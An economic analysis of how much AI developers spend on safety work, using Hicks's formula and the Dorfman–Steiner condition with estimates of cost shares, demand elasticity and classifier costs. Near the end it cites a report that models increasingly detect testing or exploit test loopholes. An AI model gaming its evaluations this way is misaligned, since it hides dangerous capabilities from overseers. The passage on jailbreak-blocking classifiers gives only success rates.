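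Applying the 4% to Anthropic's 2025 compute spending adds $272 million for classifiers. If safety also accounted for 10% of the $2.9 billion that Anthropic spent on staff and other costs, that would add another $290 million. Including safety's research compute, the total would be $808 million, or 8.3% of costs, more than three times the figure for research compute alone. The 10% is only a guess; at 5% the total would be 6.8% of costs, and at 20% it would be 11.3%. On any of these assumptions, safety is a fairly small part of Anthropic's costs, but "a few percent" may be too low.

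### Staff and publications

Safety's share of researchers could be very different from its share of compute. If safety researchers each used half as much compute as their colleagues, the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety would correspond to about 11% of researchers. If they used a quarter as much, it would correspond to about 20%.

Even a large safety staff would be a modest part of total costs, because AI developers spend so much on chips. Epoch AI's breakdown does not separate safety staff from other staff, but if one employee in ten worked on safety at average pay, their pay would be about 1.5% of MiniMax's costs and 2.3% of Z.ai's. Headcounts based on job titles can also miss safety work done outside safety teams, such as when an engineer on a product team spends half the week training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

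Publications are easier for outsiders to count. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Finke collected 59 blog posts by OpenAI from 2016 to 2025, 86 by Anthropic from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers by Google DeepMind from 2023 onwards. Finke gave each title to a language model, Gemini Flash 3, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the share of safety publications had changed over time.

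The share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI, and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke had not expected the fall at Anthropic, and suggested that the company might simply have started publishing more about its products. The samples were small, and the 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did.

Readers raised more serious problems. One noted that the count had missed a separate website where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. This would make Anthropic's safety share too low, and could produce a false decline if the company had moved more of them there over time. Another objected that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share. The same reader pointed out that all three companies leave most of their research on making language models more capable unpublished. This raises the safety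 share of what they do publish.

Finke also counted a short post as much as a project that had taken a year. The count measures what companies choose to announce, and converting it into a share of cost would require knowing what each publication cost and how much research went unpublished. The trends are hardly better evidence, since a change in publishing policy could have caused any of them.

### What a delayed release costs

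Testing can cost a developer much more than the testers' pay and the chips they use. If a model is ready except for its safety tests, each extra week of testing is a week without sales of that model. Those lost sales don't appear in a safety budget, but the tests cause them, so they belong in the cost of testing. According to Gan, Anthropic states in its filing that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities.

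Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.3 billion a week. If safety tests delayed a new model by four weeks, and the model would have raised revenue by 30% during that time, the company would lose about $1.55 billion in sales. If those sales would have earned the 40% gross margin reported for 2025, it would lose $620 million in profit. That is about one and a half times the $420 million estimated above for one quarter's safety research compute.

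If the company has to pay for the chips anyway and has no other use for them, the loss rises to nearly the full $1.55 billion. The broader estimate of 8.3% of costs, which included staff and classifiers, would put the safety budget for the quarter at about $1.2 billion. A four-week delay would then cost more than the company spent on safety in the whole quarter.

The most important assumption is how much the new model adds to revenue. If it added 10% instead of 30%, the loss would be between about $200 million and $520 million. Some customers would wait and buy later, which reduces the loss, while others might sign up with a rival and stay there. Tests cause no delay if they finish while engineers are still working on something else.

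Adding the loss to both the safety budget and total costs raises safety's cost share from 2.8% to 6.7% in the cheaper case, and from 8.3% to about 17% in the more expensive case, which uses the broader safety budget. With a product demand elasticity (η) of 2 and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2, increasing the share from 2.8% to 17% raises the own-price elasticity of derived demand (λ) from 0.25 to 0.51. Demand for safety work would be twice as elastic but still inelastic. Hicks's formula fits this cost imperfectly because a delay leaves buyers without the product instead of raising its price.

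A test that delays a release also costs more as sales grow, because the developer loses more revenue during the delay. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% over three months. If a new model would add the same percentage to revenue as before, each week of delay now costs 45% more, even if testers' pay has not changed.

Moving compute from capabilities research to safety can also delay a developer's products, even if the developer doesn't hold back a finished model. Gan's model covers an 18-month period of rapid progress, during which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. In this model, moving one percentage point of compute to safety delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay is shorter if the pace of research depends less on compute.

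Chip scarcity affects the share less than lost sales do. Anthropic states in its filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity, and Gan infers that the company values research compute above the revenue it could earn by serving customers. If every hour of chip time were worth twice what Anthropic pays for it, the share for safety research compute in the 2025 calculation would rise only from 2.5% to 3.0%, because the chips the company uses for everything else would also be worth twice as much.

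### Work that serves both safety and capability

Many kinds of research, such as training with human feedback, make a model both safer and more useful. How much of this work a developer counts as safety spending can change safety's share of costs more than any of the other corrections.

Suppose that out of every 100 units of research compute, a developer uses 6 for work that serves only safety, 20 for work that serves both safety and capability, and 74 for work that serves only capability. Safety's share of this compute depends on how the joint work is counted. It is 6% if the developer leaves out the joint work, as Anthropic did, 16% if half of it counts, and 26% if all of it does. With Anthropic's 2025 costs, these shares amount to 2.5%, 6.8% and 11% of total costs, before adding anything for staff, classifiers or delay.

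People who want to slow AI development have good reasons to count work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen count any compute with a positive effect on capabilities this way, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much as capabilities research than too little. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify everything correctly, and they want a limit on capabilities research to hold even if companies relabel projects to avoid it.

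The same rule gives too low a figure when it is used to measure the cost of safety. A better method would count the extra cost that a developer takes on for safety. If it would spend $80 million on human feedback just to make a model useful, but spends $100 million so that the model is also safe, then safety costs $20 million. Counting all the joint work would give $100 million, and leaving it out would give zero. This method is hard to apply because the $80 million is what the developer would have spent, not what it did spend, and even its own managers may not know the figure.

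How work is classified affects the elasticity of substitution (σ) as well as the cost share, as the example of plasterers born in March showed. The estimates of the share and σ used in Hicks's formula should therefore be based on the same definition of safety work.

Anthropic's 6% figure is based on a narrow definition of safety. It excludes the compute for safety classifiers and joint work such as human feedback, so it probably misses much of the company's work on product safeguards. The work it counts is likely to include proportionally more frontier-risk research. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of product safeguards, the kind of safety work that the small-share rule fits better.

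## Estimating how sensitive safety work is to its own price

The cost share is the best measured of the three numbers in Hicks's formula. Since late 2025, economists have published several estimates of how buyers of AI respond to price (η). How easily developers can replace safety work (σ) matters most when the share is small, but there seems to be no direct estimate of it.

### How buyers respond to price

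Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers and companies buy access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Sellers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.

The simplest approach is to check whether cheaper models get more use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This correlation hides much of the effect of price, because the models vary widely in quality and better ones tend to cost more and attract more buyers.

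*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. Its data consist of 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day. The elasticity was 0.55 when comparing all the open models available on a given day, and 1.08 when comparing hosts of the same model. It was 1.11 once the estimate also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

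The same method does not work for the leading closed models, because every host charges nearly the same price and the price rarely changes. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, therefore estimated η in several other ways, using weekly sales of 358 open and closed model versions. They compared versions of similar measured capability, tracked sales after a version's list price changed, and inferred η from profit margins. The last method uses the standard result that a profit-maximising seller sets its margin, as a fraction of the price, equal to 1/η. The median gross margin they observed was 73%, which implies an η of about 1.4.

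| Study | Evidence | η |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Price and use across all models | 0.05–0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Open models available on the same day | 0.55 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open model | 1.08–1.11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Versions of similar capability | about 0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sales after a change in list price | about 0.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Profit margins | about 1.4 |

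None of these figures comes from an experiment. OpenRouter chooses a host automatically for many requests, partly by price, so some of the price response that Demirer and colleagues measured may come from its software rather than from buyers. Zhang and colleagues looked for events that changed prices for reasons unrelated to quality, but found none they could use. Their estimate from list prices is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 1.49. The estimate from margins depends on which margin they use, and the 40% reported for Anthropic in 2025 would imply an η of 2.5.

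OpenRouter's customers are also unusually free to switch. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found that 60% of OpenRouter accounts had used at least two models and 70% at least two providers. Demirer and colleagues found that over half of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service used only one model in a given month, and most of the others concentrated more than 90% of their use on one model. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably respond less to price than OpenRouter's customers do, at least over a few months.

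Buyers respond much more strongly to capability than to price. In the main estimate by Zhang and colleagues, an advantage of one standard deviation in benchmark performance multiplies a version's share of use by about 15, and the best available models improve by roughly that much in a year. At that rate, a version four weeks behind its rivals loses about 20% of its sales, as much as it would lose from a price rise of about 17% if η is 1.4. Safety work that delays a release can therefore reduce a developer's sales far more than safety work that adds a few percent to its costs, but η measures only the effect of price.

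### One developer or the whole industry

Demand for one developer's product is more elastic than demand for the whole industry's, because customers can switch to a rival if only one developer raises its prices. If every developer raises prices by the same amount, switching to a rival doesn't avoid the increase, so sales fall only to the extent that buyers use less AI or turn to free models.

The demand model that Zhang and colleagues estimated gives a rough idea of how η differs between one large developer raising its price alone and all of them raising theirs together. In this model, a price rise drives away buyers in proportion to the share of the market whose prices have not risen. In early 2026 three large developers had about 27% of use each, and the remaining 19% went to free versions and small models. If a very small seller would face an elasticity of 1.87, the value that fits the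 observed margins if developers set the prices of all their versions together, then η is 1.87 × 0.73, or about 1.4, for one large developer, and 1.87 × 0.19, or about 0.36, for all three together. If the elasticity is instead 0.69, their lowest main estimate, η is 0.50 for one large developer and 0.13 for all three.

The industry figures are too low because the calculation holds total use constant, which leaves out buyers who use less AI when prices rise. The estimate of 1.1 from hosts of the same model is probably too high for the industry because it includes switching between hosts. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their estimates are short-run. Companies take time to decide what to use AI for, so several years of lower prices may increase use much more than a price cut does in a week.

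A reasonable working value is 1.4 for one developer, within a range of 0.5 to 2.5, and 0.3 for the industry, within a range of 0.1 to 1.1. The industry figure applies when every developer bears the cost, as with higher chip prices, higher salaries across the field or a law that covers them all. If one company adopts a testing programme by itself, the single-developer figure applies.

This choice also affects whether the small-share rule applies, since Hicks's condition requires η to be greater than σ. That means σ has to be below about 1.4 if the cost falls on one developer, and below about 0.3 if it falls on the whole industry.

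### Researchers and chips

The nearest evidence on σ concerns AI research in general. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute between researchers and research compute. They had 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic equation is

ln(K / H) = constant + σ ln(w / r)

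where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily.

The result changes completely under another plausible assumption, that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models. Those models have grown so fast that each experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu assumed this, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments can't replace each other at all.

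The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments almost constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and they had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

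Theoretical work has not resolved the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a σ between 0 and 1 among research tasks, without estimating it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves open whether labour, data or several kinds of compute could hold research back. Gan's model does include safety research, but a regulator sets its compute, so the model does not show how a developer would respond to a change in price.

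Even a precise estimate would be only a loose guide, because it would describe substitution within a research project, while the small-share rule depends on σ between safety work and everything else a developer pays for. Suppose researchers and chips each make up half the cost of safety work, and λ for safety work as a whole is 0.2. If researchers' pay rises by 10%, safety work becomes 5% more expensive and the developer does 1% less of it, whatever the σ between researchers and chips. The number of safety researchers does depend on that σ. Hicks's simple formula, applied to the safety team with safety work as the product, gives a fall of about 14% if σ is 2.58 and 1% if it is zero.

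### Two kinds of safety work, two estimates

Without direct evidence, the best available method is to choose a range for σ by considering what a developer could do instead of the safety work.

Product safeguards are hard to replace as a group, since speed or a low price does not make up for a product that insults customers. A developer has some alternatives, such as human moderators, a larger model that makes fewer mistakes, or a narrower product that refuses more requests. A σ between 0.1 and 0.5 seems reasonable for safeguards as a whole, though it would be much higher for any one safeguard that another could replace.

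Frontier-risk research is different because a developer can stop it without making its current product worse. Strictly, Hicks's model then has no σ to estimate, because a company that cares only about profit won't buy an input that adds nothing to what it sells, whatever the price. Developers that pay for this research must have reasons beyond their current sales. A σ between 1 and 3 is a rough way to represent work that managers can easily give up for something else.

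The table uses the simple formula, λ = κη + (1 − κ)σ, with a cost share κ of 5% for product safeguards and 3% for frontier-risk research. Both shares are assumptions, consistent with an estimated total of roughly 7–11% for Anthropic, including staff and classifiers.

| Kind of safety work | σ | λ if costs rise for all developers (η = 0.3) | λ if costs rise for one developer (η = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
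| Product safeguards, very hard to replace | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Product safeguards, partly replaceable | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Frontier-risk research, lower σ | 1 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Frontier-risk research, higher σ | 3 | 2.92 | 2.95 |

If safety work became 10% more expensive, developers would cut product safeguards by about 1–6% and frontier-risk research by about 10–30%. Because safety work is such a small share of costs, the uncertainty about η hardly affects these estimates.

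Demand for product safeguards is inelastic in every case, but the small cost share is not always the reason. With σ at 0.1 and η at 1.4, the small share makes a large difference, since λ would be 0.49 if safeguards took 30% of costs instead of 0.17 at 5%. For a cost that falls on all developers, with σ at 0.5, the smaller share makes demand slightly more elastic because σ is greater than η. λ would be 0.49 at the 5% share and 0.44 at the 30% share.

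The figures for frontier-risk research are less reliable, because its budget may not depend on profit. If a founder decides to spend $100 million a year on it, the elasticity is one, whatever σ is. The elasticity is zero if the founder instead promises to keep a team of 50 people or provide a fixed amount of compute, for as long as the promise lasts.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised this effort a fifth of the compute the company had already secured, to be used over four years. This quantity was fixed, so if OpenAI had kept the promise, a rise in the value of chips would not have reduced the team's share.

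Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between budgets. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Tech Brew later relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team had received about 1–2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

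One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team that received 1–2% in its first year would have been on schedule. The company has said that it made the commitment to AI safety in general, not to this team, so resources for other safety work may also have counted.

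The episode supports the view that a developer can do without frontier-risk research, since OpenAI went on selling its products while the team ran short of chips. It is much weaker evidence about λ, because calculating an elasticity would require knowing how much the value of OpenAI's compute had risen and how much compute the team would have received otherwise. Office politics may also explain the refusals. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Five sources said that the team's problems got worse after Altman returned, though another said that they had existed from the start.

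### Pay for safety researchers

A rise in safety researchers' pay would be a more direct test, but no public figures seem to separate their pay from other AI researchers' pay. Whitfill and Wu's wage data, which cover employees in general, show that labour became much more expensive relative to compute. This gave both safety teams and other research teams a reason to use methods that need more chips and fewer people, such as automated testing in safety work.

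Developers compete for many of the same people to do safety and capabilities research, so pay for the two groups probably rises and falls together. When both rise, safety work doesn't become much more expensive relative to capabilities work, so a developer has little reason to shift money between them. Even a large rise in pay across the industry would therefore reveal little about σ. A better test would be an event that raised pay for safety specialists alone. For example, if a government institute hired a hundred of them at high salaries, economists could compare how much safety work developers did before and after.

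Headcounts would not be enough for this test, because a developer could replace some researchers with compute. Economists would need a measure of the work itself, such as the number of tests a safety team ran on each model.

### Cheaper safety classifiers

The price of one safeguard has fallen sharply. In 2025 Anthropic introduced classifiers meant to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased compute costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that adds about 1% to compute costs and wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests.

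Most of the saving came from checking conversations in two stages. As a model writes an answer, it produces intermediate calculations that it normally discards. A simple program called a probe checks these for signs of a harmful request, at almost no extra cost, and passes suspicious conversations to a more expensive classifier. In related work, Anthropic had found that filtering with a separate small model raised the cost of running a larger one by about 25%, while reusing the larger model's own calculations needed only one extra layer of computation.

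*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that the cost and refusal rate of the first version had limited how widely it could be used. This is evidence that the quantity of a safeguard depends on its price. Calculating λ would require knowing how much traffic Anthropic screened with each version. If it had screened a tenth of its traffic with the first version and all of it with the second, the quantity would have risen tenfold while the price fell by 96%, and λ would be about 0.73. If it had screened all its traffic both times, λ would be zero. The overhead figures alone don't show which case is right, because each describes the cost of screening a given amount of traffic.

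The fall in price was not an outside event either, because Anthropic's researchers set out to make the classifiers cheaper. Hicks expected inventors to do this when an input is expensive. The researchers replaced nearly all the extra compute with a better design. A developer can thus have a high σ for the compute a safeguard uses and a low σ for the protection it provides. The design also drew on Anthropic's research into what happens inside its models, so work that buyers never see can later reduce the cost of a safeguard.

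These classifiers do not fit neatly into either kind of safety work. They filter content, but they mainly benefit the possible victims of a weapon. An ordinary customer notices only the price and the mistaken refusals.

In August 2026, OpenAI accepted a higher cost for safety. Fortune reported that the company paused training for two weeks and announced new security protocols after a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was responding to an incident, not to a change in the price of monitoring, so this case can't be used to estimate λ. It does show that a safety measure can add a large cost and that a developer may pay it anyway.

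### Assumptions that AI developers break

Most safety research does not fit Hicks's assumption that doubling output takes twice as much of every input. A developer that studies whether its model deceives people does not have to repeat the study when it gains another million customers. A more expensive study therefore doesn't raise the cost of serving each customer, and the developer has no immediate reason to raise its prices. The term κη then drops out of the formula, which removes the mechanism behind the small-share rule.

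Safeguards that run with every request fit the formula better, with κ as their share of the cost of serving a customer. Anthropic's first classifiers made up about 19% of that compute cost (23.7 divided by 123.7), and the second version makes up about 1%. With σ at 0.1 and η at 1.4, λ falls from 0.35 for the first version to 0.11 for the second. This is probably the clearest example of the small-share rule in AI safety, but Anthropic's 6% estimate leaves out this type of cost.

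Over several years, research is more like a running cost. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, mostly to newer versions from rivals. A developer has to keep paying for research to stay in business, so a lasting increase in the cost of safety research might eventually raise prices or reduce the number of releases or developers. The size of that effect depends on how many rivals survive, which Hicks's formula does not cover.

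The formula also assumes that prices follow costs. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models on OpenRouter changed price in only 1.8% of weekly observations, and that new versions often started at the old version's price. A rise in the cost of safety work may therefore not raise the prices buyers pay for months, if at all.

Developers may also be keeping prices low to attract customers. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* points out that developers charge programmers per token, with no subscription fees or volume discounts. Its theory predicts this pricing from companies that put growth ahead of short-term profit. The low estimates of η also suggest that developers are underpricing, because a seller facing an η of 0.7 could raise its price, sell less and still earn more. If developers are holding prices down, their margins are smaller than they could be, and the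 value of 1.4 calculated from those margins is too high.

Finally, the companies in Hicks's model pay for their inputs out of sales. According to Epoch AI, revenue covered about 46% of Anthropic's costs in 2025, 17% of MiniMax's in the first nine months of that year, and 9% of Z.ai's in the first half. Investors paid for the rest. Such a company can absorb a rise in the cost of safety without raising its prices, as long as investors provide the money. If they don't, safety work competes with capabilities research for a fixed sum, and the outcome depends on σ and on the managers' priorities. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, so its customers' response to price may matter more to its safety budget than it did a year earlier.

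## Working out how buyers' demand for safety reaches the budget

In Marshall's example of ale, the extra price drinkers will pay for ale with more hops represents the demand for hops. He reasoned about plaster the same way. People are often unsure how much plasterwork is worth having in a house, and the true demand price for plasterers' work is the most they would pay for the last bit of it.

Suppose a cask of ale costs $100 to make, including $2 of hops. Drinkers will pay $1.80 more for a cask with an extra dollar's worth of hops, another $1.20 for a second dollar's worth, and another $0.70 for a third. The brewer adds two dollars' worth, which doubles the hops in each cask, and stops there. If a fashion for bitter ale then doubles what drinkers will pay for extra hops, the third dollar's worth brings in $1.40, so the brewer adds that too. The brewer would make the same choices if each cask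 had started with $40 of hops, because the decision depends on the extra price and the extra cost, not on hops' share of the total cost.

AI developers rarely sell two versions of a model that differ only in safety, so price lists don't show how much extra buyers pay for it. Buyers who want safety mostly show it by choosing one developer over another, so the calculation has to include sales as well as price.

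### Growth in the whole market

Demand can reach a safety budget most simply through growth in the market. Lecture notes titled *Production of a Single Good* (2023) derive how a firm's use of inputs grows with its output, for a standard family of technologies. If input prices stay the same, the cheapest way to produce q units uses

z(q) = q^(1/r) × z(1)

of each input, where z(1) is the amount needed for one unit and r measures returns to scale. With constant returns, r is 1, and 10% more output takes 10% more of every input, whatever its cost share. If r were 1.25, so that larger producers needed less of everything per unit, the use of every input would grow by 7.9%.

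Safety research fits this formula poorly, because a developer does not have to repeat a study when it gains customers. Growth still gives the developer a reason to spend more on research. If making a model safer raises sales by 1%, that increase is worth twice as much in a market twice the size.

### The Dorfman–Steiner condition

In *Optimal Advertising and Optimal Quality*, Dorfman and Steiner (1954) worked out how much a firm should spend to make people want its product. Economists mostly apply their result to advertising, but it holds for any spending that raises sales.

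The safety responsiveness of sales (ε_S) is the percentage rise in a developer's sales when it spends 1% more on safety. Let p be the price of the product, x the quantity sold, v the cost of supplying one more unit, and S the safety budget. Profit, before other fixed costs, is (p − v)x − S. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Consider a 1% price rise. It brings in 0.01px more on existing sales, but the developer loses η percent of its sales, which costs 0.01η(p − v)x. At the most profitable price the two are equal, so (p − v)/p = 1/η.
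2. Consider a 1% rise in safety spending. It costs 0.01S and raises sales by ε_S percent, which earns 0.01ε_S(p − v)x. At the most profitable budget the two are equal, so S = ε_S(p − v)x.
3. Divide both sides by revenue, px. The budget's share of revenue is S/(px) = ε_S × (p − v)/p, or ε_S multiplied by the profit margin on each sale.
4. Replace the margin with 1/η from the first step. This gives S/(px) = ε_S/η.

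The last equation is the Dorfman–Steiner condition. A profit-maximising firm's spending on quality, as a share of revenue, equals the responsiveness of sales to that spending, divided by the price elasticity of demand.

A developer with revenue of $40 billion, a price elasticity of 2 and an ε_S of 0.02 should spend 0.02/2, or 1% of revenue, on safety, which is $0.4 billion. If it raised that spending by 1%, or $4 million, sales would rise by 0.02%, or $8 million, and half of that would be profit. The extra spending would just pay for itself, so the developer has no reason to spend more or less.

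The condition has the same form for safeguards that run with every request, whose cost grows with sales. If s is the safety cost per unit, a 1% increase in s costs 0.01sx and earns 0.01ε_S(p − v − s)x. Because s is part of the cost of supplying a unit, the margin (p − v − s)/p is again 1/η, and setting the two amounts equal gives s/p = ε_S/η.

If a developer is not charging the most profitable price, the third step is more reliable than the fourth because it requires only the margin the developer actually earns. Estimates of η below 1 suggest that some developers are not charging that price. The table gives the safety budget as a share of revenue for three margins: the 40% reported for Anthropic in 2025, the 50% in the example, and the median of 73% that Zhang and colleagues observed on OpenRouter. Gross margins are only a rough measure of what a developer earns on one more sale.

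| ε_S | 40% margin | 50% margin | 73% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.04 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.20 | 8.0% | 10.0% | 14.6% |

Buyers who are very sensitive to price tend to reduce developers' safety spending, even if they care about safety as much as other buyers do. They force developers to accept thinner margins, so developers earn less from each sale they win by being safer.

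### A small share as a result

If ε_S doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, the developer in the example should spend 2% of its revenue on safety, which doubles its budget to $0.8 billion if revenue stays the same. A developer that already spent 10% of its revenue on safety would also double its budget if its ε_S doubled, so the percentage response doesn't depend on the starting share. The share is small because sales respond weakly to safety spending, so it cannot explain that weak response.

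The budget exactly doubles only if ε_S stays at its new level as the developer spends more. If each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before, ε_S may fall as the budget grows. In Tsoy's formula, doubling the cost of accidents raises spending on safety data by 74% if β is 0.25, compared with the 41% calculated earlier for a β of 1.

The budget should also reflect how long the effects of safety work last. Levy and Simon, in *A generalization that makes useful the Dorfman–Steiner theorem with respect to advertising*, called the original rule trivial for advertising because it covers only one period, and extended it to effects that arrive with a lag. Safety work can also take years to build a reputation. If 70% of its effect on sales in one year survives into the next, and the developer discounts future profit at 10% a year, the total effect is worth 1/(1 − 0.7/1.1), or 2.75 times the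 first-year effect. The developer should then spend 2.75 times as much as first-year sales alone would justify. A developer that judges safety work by this quarter's sales will spend too little even to maximise its own profit.

### What happens when safety work becomes more expensive

The same model predicts how a developer responds to the price of safety work, and the prediction differs from the small-share rule. If ε_S and the margin stay the same, the developer spends a fixed percentage of revenue on safety. When safety work becomes 10% more expensive, that budget buys 9.1% less of it. The product is then slightly less safe and sells slightly less, which reduces revenue and the budget by about 0.2%. The total cut in safety work is 9.3%. In general,

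λ = 1/(1 − ε_S)

if ε_S measures the response of sales to the quantity of safety work. With ε_S at 0.02, λ is 1.02. With ε_S at 0.2, which would make safety 10% of revenue in the example, λ is 1.25. A smaller share does go with a lower λ here, but λ never falls below one. Under the small-share rule, by contrast, a hard-to-replace input with a tiny share has a λ close to zero.

The two predictions differ because Marshall's builders need plaster to sell a house at all, whereas this developer can sell a slightly less safe model to slightly fewer people. Some safeguards, like plaster, are necessary for a sale. If a bank requires a model to pass a certain test, a developer that falls short loses the sale and one that exceeds the standard gains nothing. The developer will therefore do the same amount of safety work over a wide range of prices, and λ will be close to zero. Tsoy's formula gives λ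 = 1/(1 + β), which lies between these extremes.

A developer whose sales barely respond to safety can thus be quite sensitive to the price of safety work. We can infer little about λ from a budget that responds weakly to buyers' wishes, or about buyers' wishes from a low λ.

### From spending to sales in three links

For safety spending to raise sales, the money has to make the model safer, buyers have to notice, and those who notice have to buy more because of it. ε_S is the product of three elasticities:

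ε_S = (sales to perceived safety) × (perceived to actual safety) × (actual safety to spending)

Suppose these are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and actual safety is the number of requests a model handles per serious failure. A developer that spends 10% more on safety makes its model 2% safer. Buyers' opinion of its safety improves by 0.4%, and sales rise by 0.2%. That gives the ε_S of 0.02 used above, since 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02.

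Because ε_S is the product of three elasticities, buyers can care a great deal about safety and still have almost no effect on the budget. With the other two illustrative values unchanged, ε_S would be only 0.08 even if sales rose by 2% for every 1% improvement in perceived safety. It would be zero if buyers could not perceive an improvement at all. A survey in which most customers call safety important is evidence about only one of the three elasticities.

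### Customers who might leave

How much sales respond to perceived safety depends on customers who might or might not buy. Spence (1975) argued in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* that prices do not reflect how much quality is worth to inframarginal customers, who would buy the product anyway.

Suppose a model costs $50 a month per customer to supply and has 1,000 customers, who each pay $100 a month. Half of them are committed, and would pay up to $120 for the current model and $20 more for a safer one. The other half would pay no more than $100 for the current model and $2 more for a safer one. Making the model safer costs $6 a month per customer.

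The developer currently earns $50,000 a month. If it sold the safer model to everyone for $102, it would earn $46,000. If it charged $140 and kept only the committed customers, it would earn $42,000. It therefore leaves the model as it is, although the improvement would cost $6 per customer and be worth $11 to the average customer.

The error can also go the other way. Amir, Gama and Maret (2019), in *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing*, apply Spence's analysis to products such as organic food. They explain that, at a fixed output, a monopolist provides too little quality if its marginal customers value quality less than the average customer does, and too much if they value it more. The marginal customers for AI might be hospitals and banks that have not yet adopted it because they worry about mistakes. A developer trying to win them could spend more on safety than its existing customers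 want.

Amir and colleagues show that a monopolist always provides too little quality if the price is fixed instead. Existing customers benefit from an improvement without paying more, so the monopolist earns only the profit on extra sales. It stops improving the product when that profit no longer covers the cost, even though existing customers' gains would still make further improvements worthwhile. The fixed-price case may describe AI better over a few months, since closed models on OpenRouter seldom change price. But AI developers have rivals, so they have more customers to win or lose than a monopolist does.

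### Safety that buyers cannot judge

Amir and colleagues assume that buyers perceive quality correctly, and suggest that eco-labels might make this true of green products. Buyers of AI can time a model's answers and compare prices, but they cannot easily see how the model would behave in a situation that comes up once in a million requests. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe the danger of buyers being unable to judge quality. When buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, they will pay only an average price for either. Owners of good cars then have less reason to sell, which lowers the average quality further.

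Reputation can prevent this outcome. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a seller will maintain quality if the profit it expects from future sales is worth more than what it could save by cheating. Suppose a developer could save $100 million by skipping some tests, and exposure would cost it $2 billion in future profit. Skipping them pays if the chance of exposure is less than 5%. Customers see AI models invent facts every week, so reputation gives a developer a strong reason to prevent this. It gives a much weaker reason to prevent failures that are rare or look like somebody else's fault. It also works less well for a company that expects little future profit and so has less to lose.

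Even developers find some kinds of safety hard to measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that reliable testing before release has become more difficult. Models more often detect that they are being tested, or exploit loopholes in the test, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. Customers usually know less than the developer. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, but most risk management is still voluntary. A customer who reads a framework may have no way to check how well the company follows it.

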